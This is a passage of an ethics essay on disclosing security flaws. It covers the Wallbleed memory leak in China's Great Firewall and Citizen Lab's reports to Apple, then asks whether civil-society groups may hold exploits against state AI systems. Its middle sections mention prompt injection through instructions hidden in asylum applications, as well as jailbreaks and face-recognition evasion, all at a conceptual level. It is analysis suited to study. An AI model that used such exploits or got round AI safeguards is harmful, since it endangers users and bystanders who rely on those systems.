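AI may now be making evasion cheaper. *$1 of GPT-5.1 Tokens Found New Ways Around China's Great Firewall* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI system found its first way past Chinese censorship for less than a dollar. A censor could run the same kind of search and close the gaps first, so it is hard to say which side gains more.

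### What Wallbleed leaked

Unlike these writers, the researchers who studied Wallbleed had to decide what to do with a real flaw in a working state system.

Part of the Great Firewall, China's national internet censorship system, interferes with the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. When someone looks up a banned site, a device at China's network border sends back a false address that arrives before the real one. At least three kinds of device do this, and one had a programming error that made it attach up to 125 bytes of its own memory to the false address in reply to certain lookups. That memory contained scraps of other people's internet traffic.

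| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | The researchers begin to study the flaw |
| November 2021 | They start two years of data collection |
| June 2023 | They begin scanning the wider internet for affected addresses |
| 2023 | Two other researchers find the flaw independently |
| September–November 2023 | The censors install an incomplete fix |
| March 2024 | The censors finish the fix |
| 2025 | The researchers present their paper |

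For *Wallbleed*, Fan, Sippe and colleagues (2025) sent about 100 lookups a second from an American university to a server they rented in China, and received 5.1 billion replies containing leaked memory. They searched the replies and found about 2 million matches for the label that precedes a web cookie (text that can keep a user logged in) and nearly 27,000 for a label that precedes a password. The cookie matches average about one every 32 seconds for two years, although some probably contained too little of the cookie to be useful.

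To confirm that the memory held real traffic, the researchers sent their own marked messages across the border and later recovered parts of them in 3,521 replies. In August 2023, a scan found the flaw on the routes to about 242 million internet addresses. Nearly all were in China, but at least 6,800 appeared to be elsewhere, because some traffic between other countries passes through China's network.

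The researchers could watch from outside as the censors fixed the devices in blocks in autumn 2023, several of them late in the morning on working days. The fix missed one case, so a slightly different lookup still produced a leak until March 28, 2024. Some people got the final fix later than others even within this one state system: in the last hour before it was complete, about 80% of the addresses still affected belonged to China's education and research network, which seems to maintain its part of the firewall separately.

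It isn't publicly known why the censors acted when they did. The researchers had been looking up one obscure site, which the censors apparently took off their list of banned names in August 2023. Repairs began a month later. Fan and colleagues don't connect the two events, but billions of odd lookups for one site could easily have attracted attention, and anyone who uses an exploit on that scale risks revealing it.

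### Why the researchers planned to report it

Fan and colleagues considered whether reporting the flaw would help the Great Firewall. They decided to learn as much as they could from it and then report it to CNCERT, China's national centre for computer emergencies. The censors finished fixing the flaw before the researchers reported it.

They give two reasons for that decision. The flaw endangered users' privacy, and once it became public, people who cared less about users could exploit it. Fixing it also wouldn't strengthen censorship, because the devices would block the same lookups as before. They say they would have no obligation to report a flaw that only made the firewall miss some connections and didn't add to the risk for users. They write that their allegiance is "not to bug-fixing in the abstract, but to the security of users", and that the only correct fix for the firewall is to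 remove it.

This rule is clear and deals with the problem Albert and colleagues raised. It is based on how the flaw affects the people who have to live with the system, and how a fix would affect them.

The rule supports reporting Wallbleed, but not waiting more than two years to do it. In the inequality B + F > (r + l) × H × g, which weighs another year of secrecy against the harm that a report would prevent, F is the harm that a fix would do to the subjects. For Wallbleed, F was close to zero, so only B, the value of what the researchers could learn, could justify the delay. They learned a good deal about how the firewall works and how its operators maintain it, and suggested that such knowledge might prevent greater harm later, which is possible but hard to check. During the delay, anyone else who found the flaw could collect the same cookies and passwords.

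Two other researchers, Sakamoto and Wedwards, independently discovered Wallbleed in 2023 and proposed several attacks that would use it. Both also co-wrote the 2025 paper. One known rediscovery within about two years isn't enough to estimate how often such flaws are rediscovered, but it shows that the original discoverers could not count on being the only people who knew.

The usual rules in computer security would have favoured an earlier report. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) quotes the expectations of two other leading conferences. USENIX Security expects researchers to report flaws as soon as they discover them unless they have strong and convincing reasons not to. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy considers a report 45 to 90 days before publication consistent with authors' obligations. The researchers could have met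 the second standard by postponing publication, but under the first they would have needed a very good argument for a delay of more than two years.

### The reviewers' reservations

The Wallbleed paper appeared at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). According to CyberInsider's *Wallbleed flaw in China's Great Firewall exposed private data*, the programme committee recognised its technical contribution but did not endorse its methods. The committee was concerned about the risks of actively probing a government's censorship system, and advised researchers to get legal guidance before similar studies.

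*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) had described a similar hypothetical case, in which a committee accepts an ethically doubtful paper but attaches a note explaining its concerns. The committee can then keep the knowledge available without approving of how the researchers got it. The note doesn't help the people whose data the researchers collected, and later researchers may conclude that they can ignore the warning and still publish.

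Fan and colleagues have a good answer to the worry about damaging the firewall. The firewall's devices work on a copy of passing traffic, so a crash would interrupt censorship but probably not internet access. For the first 18 months, the researchers also sent traffic only to machines they controlled.

The objection about personal data is harder to answer. The university's ethics board had exempted the study because it didn't count as research on human subjects, even though the researchers had told the board that the leaked memory might contain other people's traffic. The conference's reviewers asked the researchers to challenge the exemption. The researchers declined, arguing that ethics boards apply a narrow legal definition and can't settle every ethical question.

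The Wallbleed researchers took precautions. Their software counted the cookies and passwords it found without displaying them, and they deleted the data before publication. They also admit that, in hindsight, they could have collected less. For example, they learned of one change in the firewall from the first four bytes of each leak, but they collected more than 120. They argue that they couldn't have known in advance which bytes would matter. That may justify collecting everything for a few weeks, but it only weakly justifies doing so for two years.

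### A flaw that the censors may have exported

In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the company's main product from its leaked code and matched its behaviour to parts of the Great Firewall, the system in which Wallbleed was found. Cimpanu (2026) notes in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* that the company has also exported censorship tools to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

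If an exported system leaked people's data in the same way, a report to CNCERT might protect users in China but not those in Myanmar. This is only a possibility, because the part of the firewall that matched Geedge's code is not publicly known to have had the Wallbleed flaw.

Antipov reports that the Geedge researchers withheld the code and their working copy because of the ethical risks, but offered access to responsible researchers and to organisations with no part in deploying censorship. The original files had already leaked, so withholding them mainly denied other governments a version that was ready to run. People who develop ways around censorship could still request access.

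### Citizen Lab's reports to Apple

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, faces a simpler version of this decision. It investigates spyware such as Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, forwarded suspicious text messages to Citizen Lab. Working with the security company Lookout, Citizen Lab found that the messages led to an iPhone exploit and told Apple, which released a fix about two weeks after the first message.

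In 2021 Citizen Lab found another exploit on a Saudi activist's phone, one that worked without the owner touching anything. The lab sent the evidence to Apple on September 7, and Apple released a fix on September 13. In 2023 the lab reported another exploit, which Apple also fixed.

In these cases a state was attacking a product the public relies on. A fix protected the activist and everyone else with an iPhone, and it hurt NSO Group and its customers. Some of those customers may have been pursuing real criminals, as the company says they do, but that matters much less than protecting more than a billion vulnerable phones. Waiting might have helped Citizen Lab identify more victims, as it helped Fan and colleagues study the firewall, but it would also have left those phones open to attack.

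Reporting an iPhone flaw at once is consistent with refusing to harden a state's face recognition. Jonathon Penney, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on that subject, was himself at Citizen Lab. Both choices are meant to protect the person the state is watching.

### How far Wallbleed resembles a flaw in an AI model

The rule that Fan and colleagues used applies well to AI models. Suppose a police force's model can be made to reveal the names of witnesses. The flaw endangers those witnesses, so the finder should try to get it fixed, even if that means helping a police force they dislike. If the same force's cameras merely fail to recognise an altered photograph, the rule creates no duty to report the flaw. A model that the public also uses is closer to the iPhone, so the argument for reporting its flaws is much stronger.

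The rule gives a less clear answer when one weakness has both effects. Fixing Wallbleed stopped the leak without changing the censorship, because the error was in a small piece of code that had little to do with which sites the firewall blocked. The effects of a flaw in an AI model are often harder to separate. For example, an immigration ministry might use a model that reads asylum applications and follows instructions hidden in them. Applicants could use this flaw to extract other people's files or to overturn an unfair automatic rejection. A filter that catches hidden instructions would probably stop both. Whoever found the flaw would have to weigh the privacy of many applicants against the only remedy that some of them have.

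A complete fix is also less likely for a prompt injection than it was for Wallbleed, where the censors' second attempt ended the leak. Users' data may remain at risk even after a quick report and a repair, which somewhat weakens the case for reporting.

Fan and colleagues could report only to a body of the Chinese state. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model can often tell a separate developer, perhaps in another country, and may be able to get it fixed without dealing directly with the operator, though the developer might still pass the report on.

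The Great Firewall was also unusually easy to study from abroad because it answered lookups from outside China as well as from inside. Most models on government networks are closed to outsiders, and testing whether a disguise defeats a police camera may require walking past one. Researchers will therefore often have weaker evidence than Fan and colleagues had about whether a flaw exists and whom it harms. They may also be unable to check a repair. The Wallbleed researchers could keep testing the firewall, which is how they discovered that the first fix had failed. Someone who reports a leak in a ministry's internal model may have to rely on the ministry's assurance that it has stopped.

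## Whether civil-society groups may hold exploits against state AI

The Wallbleed researchers exploited a leak in China's censorship system for two years to study it. A campaign group, newsroom or legal charity might want to go further and keep an exploit against a police or welfare model for as long as it works. Whether it may do so depends a great deal on its purpose.

### Four purposes that people run together

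A group could hold an exploit in order to:

- audit the system, for example by extracting enough of a welfare model to see whether it marks people down for their nationality
- let people avoid the system, for example with a tool that alters photographs so that police software can't match the faces
- disrupt the system, so that it stops working for everyone
- threaten the operator with disruption or exposure unless it changes its policy

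An argument for using exploits to audit a state's AI doesn't justify using them to avoid its decisions. Taxpayers may be entitled to know how a tax office's model picks people for inspection, but that doesn't entitle them to escape inspection. A group conducting an audit needs the exploit only until it has documented its findings, so auditing can justify weeks or months of secrecy but hardly a permanent collection.

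A right to avoid a system does not include a right to break it. A protester who alters her own photograph affects one match, but someone who shuts down the whole face-recognition service also affects other people, such as parents whose missing child the police are using it to find.

A group that threatens to disrupt a state AI system has to justify the disruption as well as its demand. Nothing breaks if the operator gives in, but the threat works only if the operator believes the group will carry it out. Threats also let the group seek more than the disruption itself would achieve. A group that could defend using an exploit to stop one unlawful deportation might use the same exploit to demand a new immigration law.

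One exploit can often serve several of these purposes, so a group's stated purpose does little to prevent other uses. Staff who extracted a model for an audit may want to use the same access to disrupt the system a year later, after a crackdown.

### The argument for holding

The case for holding can be set out in five premises:

1. The people the system watches or judges have no effective remedy when it wrongs them.
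2. Reporting the flaw would strengthen the abuse, because the operator would fix it.
3. States keep software flaws for their own purposes, so they can't claim that keeping one is always wrong.
4. Keeping this flaw does little harm to anyone else.
5. A group may keep a means of protecting people from a serious wrong if it has no better way to protect them and does little harm to others.

If all five premises are true, the group may hold the exploit, provided that holding it protects someone. Premise 2 gives the group a reason not to report the flaw, but it doesn't show that keeping the exploit protects anyone. The group could instead delete its notes and tell nobody. If it has no realistic plan for using the exploit, keeping it creates a risk without protecting anyone.

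Premise 3 gives the argument hardly any support. It shows that governments are inconsistent, but a practice doesn't become right because governments do it too. Governments can also answer that their agencies are accountable to ministers, legislators and courts, although the secrecy of the American process weakens that answer.

The argument depends mostly on premises 1 and 4, which are factual claims about a particular system. Barez and colleagues give reasons to take premise 1 seriously even in democracies. They report that British and French interception laws kept oversight bodies from inspecting the raw data, and that courts reviewed live face recognition at protests only months after police had used it. Slow review still counts as a remedy, though, and whether it is good enough depends on how much harm people suffer while they wait.

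Premise 4 may be harder to establish. A group that has tested its exploit on one system can't rule out that a hospital or a children's charity is running a model with the same flaw.

### Objections and replies

Nobody elected the group, and outsiders can't dismiss its leaders. *Re-thinking civil disobedience* made a similar complaint about WikiLeaks, which kept its internal workings secret and depended on Julian Assange alone to make decisions. In the best reply, *An Ethical Framework for Hacking Operations* (2021), the political theorist Ross Bellaby argues that a person who sees someone under attack need not wait for the police before helping. This argument is persuasive for a tool that people choose to use on their own photographs, but it fails for disruption, which imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them.

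It also does not make the group's judgement reliable. After a police officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, the hacker collective Anonymous published the home address and children's names of the officer it held responsible, but it had identified the wrong officer (Delmas, 2018, *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?*).

Exploits would also be easier to steal from a charity than from the NSA, which lost hacking tools to the Shadow Brokers. Defenders can reply that a group would hold only one or two exploits against a single system, while the NSA's tools worked on Windows computers everywhere. That reply holds if a thief could use the exploit only against that system. Otherwise it fails, because the risk of theft grows with the number of groups holding exploits. If 20 groups each have an independent 5% chance of losing an exploit in a given year, there is a 64% chance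 that at least one of them will. A jailbreak may also be a page of text or less, which a departing employee can remember.

A hostile state could steal an exploit from a civil-society group and use it. Supporters of holding exploits usually reply that the state's intelligence services would find the flaw anyway. This weakens their case, because if the flaw is that easy to find, the operator will probably find it too, and the exploit won't protect anyone for long. Theft does less harm when the hostile state is itself the target. If a censor steals a way around its own filter, the group loses its tool but few other people are worse off.

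Someone in the group may be tempted to sell the exploit. Brokers have advertised more than $2 million for a single phone exploit, which is more than many small charities spend in a year. The group could make staff sign contracts, or divide the exploit so that no one person has all of it. These measures help protect the files, but the person who found the exploit still knows how it works. Holding the exploit for only a short period helps more, because it leaves less time for anyone to be tempted.

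Holding exploits could damage trust in researchers generally. Ministries might refuse access to all outside testers, and developers might narrow their promises not to sue. A group can reduce this risk by publishing its policy in advance and staying separate from organisations that report flaws. This works fairly well when different organisations do the holding and the reporting, but badly when one organisation does both. Apple, for example, would have good reason to be wary of Citizen Lab if it suspected the lab of reporting some iPhone flaws and keeping others.

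The most difficult objection is that every group believes its cause is just. People who believe that vaccines are poison could use the same argument to justify holding an exploit against a health ministry's model. Defenders reply that the permission depends on whether the system really wrongs people, as a right of self-defence doesn't extend to everyone who claims it. Under Bellaby's framework, some sincere hackers act wrongly. When the US government closed the file-sharing site Megaupload, Anonymous shut down the websites of the Justice Department and several entertainment companies. Bellaby considers these attacks unjustified because the closure threatened nobody's vital interests.

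The reply succeeds in principle, but the vaccine group will apply the same principle and get the wrong answer, so someone outside the group has to check its facts.

### What Rawls's publicity condition rules out

Most philosophers who write about civil disobedience start from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which defines it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience* reproduces the passage in which Rawls says it is "engaged in openly with fair notice". Rawls saw civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, which the majority has to hear before it can respond.

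Rawls also expected protesters to accept arrest. Edyvane and Kulenovic explain in *Disruptive Disobedience* that protesters who do so show respect for the legal system as a whole while opposing one part of it.

A group that secretly holds an exploit makes no public appeal, so it fails Rawls's publicity condition. It could partly meet the condition by giving its name and announcing that it has an exploit against a particular police model, while withholding the method. The public could then judge its reasons. But the operator would start looking for the flaw, and an announcement accompanied by a demand would be a threat. Rawls allowed civil disobedience to warn people but not to threaten them.

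This failure shows that holding an exploit in secret isn't civil disobedience, but not that it is wrong. Holding one may not even be illegal, in which case the group hasn't disobeyed anything.

Rawls's theory of civil disobedience is meant for a nearly just democracy. He wrote that persistent violation of basic liberties "invites either submission or resistance", and he recognised covert lawbreaking, which he called conscientious evasion, giving the example of secretly breaking the laws that required Americans to return escaped slaves. Publicity is therefore a poor test for a group that opposes a dictatorship. In a democracy, the group has to explain why it can't act openly.

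Rawls normally expected people to try legal means before breaking the law, though he made an exception for extreme cases. Edyvane and Kulenovic reject a strict last-resort rule because a democracy nearly always offers another election, petition or lawsuit. Under such a rule, the American civil rights movement would have been wrong to break the law while it was also running legal campaigns.

They are right about the strict rule, but a weaker one makes more sense for exploits than for protests, because a group can permanently lose control of an exploit, while a sit-in ends when people go home. Before keeping an exploit, a group should at least try any lawful remedy that could work in time.

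### Covert and uncivil resistance

Edyvane and Kulenovic defend some secret lawbreaking in democracies as "disruptive disobedience". Its aim is to end a practice without first persuading anyone, so secrecy is acceptable if it makes the disruption more effective. Their defence covers only practices that exclude citizens from something they need for equal citizenship, such as shelter, education or public spaces. Officials may treat these citizens' protests as antisocial behaviour even when they have every legal right to protest.

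Edyvane and Kulenovic test the idea on two cases. Aaron Swartz, an internet activist, secretly downloaded 4.8 million research articles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, apparently to share them and make charging for access unworkable. They think their argument may cover Swartz, because his plan needed secrecy. The argument doesn't cover Anonymous's attack on PayPal for refusing to serve WikiLeaks, since the attackers wanted to punish a company and could have done so openly with a boycott.

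The theory applies well to a welfare-scoring system that denies people the money they live on. But it defends disruption as a way to end an exclusion, so it does not justify holding an exploit without using it.

Delmas's categories of political hacking separate the purposes of holding exploits quite well. An audit that exposes a secret government system resembles whistleblowing. Delmas accepts whistleblowing if it reveals serious wrongdoing or a policy the public ought to debate, and if the whistleblower takes care to limit harm and first tries to publish lawfully. This argument does not support keeping the exploit after publication.

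Helping people avoid a system is closest to what Delmas calls electronic humanitarianism. When Egypt cut off the internet in 2011, the hacker group Telecomix set up dial-up connections and faxed the numbers to offices, universities and coffee shops. Delmas considers such help easy to justify in many cases, even though terrorists can use the same tools. Nor does Delmas think breaking an authoritarian regime's internet rules is even presumptively wrong. However, Telecomix spread its tools as widely as it could, whereas a group with a secret flaw often has to ration its use because wide use would alert the operator.

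Disruption and threats mostly fall under vigilantism, which Delmas defines to include a "credible threat of use". She thinks vigilantism is rarely justified. It might be justified if the hackers target a real wrongdoer, do not endanger or intimidate any individuals, and can reasonably expect the authorities to do nothing. Her argument therefore strongly supports only avoidance, even though she is known for defending uncivil resistance.

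### Harm to bystanders and the defence of others

The philosopher Kenneth Himma is stricter. In *Hacking as Politically Motivated Civil Disobedience*, he distinguishes whether the state should punish an act from whether the act is permissible, so a political hacker may have acted wrongly even if a court ought to be lenient. Himma accepts political intrusions that do no great harm to innocent people, and would allow less harm when society is deeply divided over the hacker's cause.

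Delmas objects that Himma excludes electronic privacy and freedom from the causes that can justify digital disobedience. The objection is fair, since new technology tends to raise issues on which no consensus exists yet. But Himma's concern for bystanders still applies. If someone disrupts a welfare office and delays a claimant's benefit, the claimant is harmed, however good the cause. A held exploit does no such harm until somebody uses or steals it, so by Himma's standard the holder has to consider whom a leak would hurt.

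Bellaby takes the most permissive view, that hackers may defend people whose vital interests the state threatens or negligently fails to protect. These interests include physical and mental integrity, autonomy, liberty and privacy. The response has to be proportionate and aimed at those responsible. An occasional mistake by a sound institution doesn't justify hacking, and hackers shouldn't act against a properly reached court judgment unless they have new evidence.

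When San Francisco's transit agency, BART, cut off phone service to hinder a protest in 2011, Anonymous retaliated, in part by releasing personal information about 2,400 BART customers. Bellaby accepts that some action was justified but condemns the release.

Bellaby and Delmas differ most over threats. Bellaby accepts pressure, "even blackmail", against the governments of Uganda and Nigeria over laws that persecuted gay people. Anonymous had threatened to release evidence of official corruption if the governments didn't follow its order. If the officials had given in, the public might never have seen that evidence. A group that offers to keep quiet about a flaw in return for a policy change creates the same problem. The deal leaves anyone the flaw endangers exposed, so Delmas's caution is more convincing for exploits.

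### Legal exposure

Holding an exploit generally carries less legal risk than using one, but legal protections for researchers mostly cover people who want the flaw fixed.

| | Main law | Keeping an exploit | Protection for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Not an offence in itself under the Act, which punishes unauthorised access, damage and extortionate threats | A 2022 Justice Department policy tells federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research |
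| United Kingdom | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | An offence if the holder made or obtained it intending a computer crime | Parliament wrote the Act without a research defence; the security minister said in December 2025 that the government was considering one |
| European Union | National laws under a 2013 directive | Members must punish making or obtaining tools with intent to commit the main computer crimes | Varies by country; Belgium and Portugal protect researchers who meet strict conditions |

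The American policy covers testing meant to find or correct a security flaw, and the researcher must use the results mainly to make the type of product tested, or its users, safer. A group that wants police cameras to keep failing would struggle to qualify. The policy also doesn't stop private lawsuits or prosecutions by individual states. Belgium and Portugal require prompt reporting, so a group that withholds a flaw for a year would lose legal protection there.

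American copyright rules let security researchers bypass certain digital locks, but they may not cover auditors who look for discrimination, because a biased score isn't obviously a security flaw. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a similar exemption for research into bias and other harmful outputs of AI models.

The legal risk depends largely on what the group does. Testing a lawful copy of an open-weight model on your own computer is usually safe if you follow the licence. Altering your own photograph doesn't involve breaking into a system either, though Germany and France restrict face coverings at demonstrations. Entering a closed government system can be a crime even if it causes no damage. Disrupting the system adds offences for damage, and making a threat may amount to extortion or blackmail.

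The penalties can be severe. Swartz faced up to 35 years in prison and killed himself in 2013 before trial. Jeremy Hammond received a ten-year sentence for hacking the intelligence company Stratfor and leaking its files. Delmas notes that American authorities have also used racketeering, terrorism and treason laws against political hackers. If the system is military, secrecy laws may make it a crime for the group merely to possess or pass on some of what it learns.

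### Conditions for holding

The objections suggest that a group should have to meet seven conditions, most of which have some counterpart in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

| Condition | What it is meant to prevent | Closest part of the VEP |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow target: the exploit affects only the function that wrongs people | Disruption of useful services | The board can limit how agencies use a flaw |
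| No shared users at risk: the flaw exposes nobody who relies on the same model, and none of the subjects' own data | Harm to strangers if the flaw stays open or leaks | Questions about how widely people use the product and how much damage an attacker could do |
| No lawful remedy that could work in time | Groups overriding courts and voters | A question about whether the agency could get the same result another way |
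| Outside review | Groups judging their own cause | Several agencies vote, but nobody from outside government does |
| A time limit | Growing risks of theft, sale and rediscovery | A yearly review with no final date |
| Secure storage | Theft | Not among the board's listed questions |
| A default to disclose | Retention through doubt or inertia | The same default |

The biggest difference is that the American board weighs its considerations against each other, so a flaw's value for spying can outweigh a large risk to the public, whereas under the conditions above, failing any one of them ends the hold. One reason for the stricter rule is that a small charity probably has weaker security than a state and has no legislature watching it. The rule may seem unfair because a state can do much more damage, but that is a better reason to tighten the rules for states than to loosen them for charities.

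A group that fails a condition or runs out of time should normally report the flaw to whoever can fix it. This rule needs an exception for flaws that only let people escape censorship and don't add to their risk, which the Wallbleed researchers denied any duty to report. The group could instead publish the fact that the system fails, destroy its exploit and leave the operator to find the cause.

Outside reviewers might include a security specialist, a human-rights lawyer and someone from the community the system affects. They would usually need evidence of what the exploit does, but not the method. Under a repressive government, they would have to be based abroad. Reviewers who approve an illegal use could face prosecution, so some would probably refuse to consider disruption at all.

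Bellaby has proposed part of such a process for hackers in general. They would publish their aims, let others object and supply new information, and then decide collectively. Bellaby suggests Reddit, where members vote posts up or down, as a model. For exploits, an open forum would warn the operator, whose staff could also vote. A small panel would be safer but would lose the wide range of opinion that Bellaby wants. Neither the coordination center that Longpre and colleagues proposed nor the separate clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed would provide the missing process, because both are meant to pass on reports of flaws.

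### A welfare-fraud score

The Dutch government used SyRI, a system that combined personal records to pick out people for fraud investigations. Barez and colleagues list it among the secret scores whose discriminatory features went undetected for years. Civil-society groups sued, and the government refused to reveal the model, partly because people might adjust their behaviour to it. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, in part because nobody could check how it worked.

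The groups won without an exploit, so a group holding one would not have met the condition about lawful remedies. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports later obtained a similar model from the city of Rotterdam through freedom-of-information requests and audited it. But Dutch remedies have sometimes come far too late. The tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits for years before the government resigned over this in January 2021. A group could reasonably hold an exploit for a few months to document discrimination for a court, if the flaw exposed nobody's records.

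The group should be much more reluctant to help claimants avoid the score. Suppose investigators visit the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Each person who uses the exploit to leave that list moves someone else onto it, probably someone who has never heard of the group. Under an unaccountable government, such as one that uses the score to cut off its opponents' food aid, the case for a secret audit is stronger because the group can publish its findings abroad, but helping individuals avoid the score still shifts some of the harm to other people.

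### Face recognition at protests

In March 2018, South Wales Police scanned faces at a protest outside an arms fair in Cardiff. The Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that the force had used facial recognition unlawfully. The ruling helped later protesters, but it couldn't restore anonymity to people the police had already scanned.

In a country with such courts, a group has good reason to publish how often the software fails and to bring a case. Where the law allows, it can also openly distribute tools that people apply to their own pictures. Keeping such a tool secret adds little, since protesters can't use a tool they don't know about. If the tool also defeats a bank's identity checks, the group should tell the bank, even though the police may then hear of it.

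Russia offers no comparable remedy. Moscow police apparently used face recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had protested alone on the city's metro in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Glukhin in 2023, after Russia had stopped accepting its judgments. A group abroad could defensibly give protesters a tool based on an evasion method while keeping the method itself from the Russian police. The group would have to warn protesters that the tool may fail and that police may arrest anyone caught with it.

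### A censorship model

Civil-society groups can most easily defend withholding an exploit when it is a blind spot in an authoritarian government's political filter. Readers there can't vote the censor out or expect a fair hearing in court, and fixing the blind spot would directly harm them.

The conditions still exclude some flaws in the same filter. If a flaw reveals who wrote the blocked posts, the group should report it, because those writers could go to prison. The group should also find out whether any public service shares the flaw. The censor may change the filter at any time, so reviewers should check every few months that the blind spot still exists and that people are benefiting from it.

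A democratic government might use a similar model to find images of child abuse, under a law that lets people appeal. A gap in that filter mainly helps abusers, so the group should report it at once. If the filter also removes lawful posts, the group can publish examples of them without revealing how to evade it.

### A military targeting assistant

The people a targeting assistant endangers often live in another country. They can't vote in the state that might bomb them, and its courts may refuse to hear their cases. Even a democracy can therefore leave them without a remedy, which makes premise 1 stronger here than in many domestic cases.

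Premise 4 is much weaker. An enemy army would value an exploit that makes the assistant miss its targets, and a civil-society group is poorly equipped to keep it from a foreign intelligence service. The group also can't predict what soldiers would do when the assistant fails. They might cancel a strike, or choose the target by a cruder method and kill more people.

An exploit that merely hides civilians has a similar problem. Suppose a marking on a roof makes the assistant ignore a hospital. If fighters copy the marking, the army will train its software to disregard the marking and may become more suspicious of real hospitals.

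Disrupting an army's AI is hard to justify even when the army serves a dictatorship. Bellaby's argument about defending others would support it in principle if the army were massacring civilians and the exploit could stop the killing. But the group would be taking part in a war, and advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross warned in 2023 that civilian hackers who do so can lose their legal protection from attack.

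Auditing is easier to defend than holding exploits, and it doesn't require a stockpile of them. As Vals AI showed, testers can learn a lot from commercial models without entering a military network. If a group discovers that an assistant mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles, it should tell the developer and the army immediately, whichever government is involved, because the error endangers the people in the ambulances.
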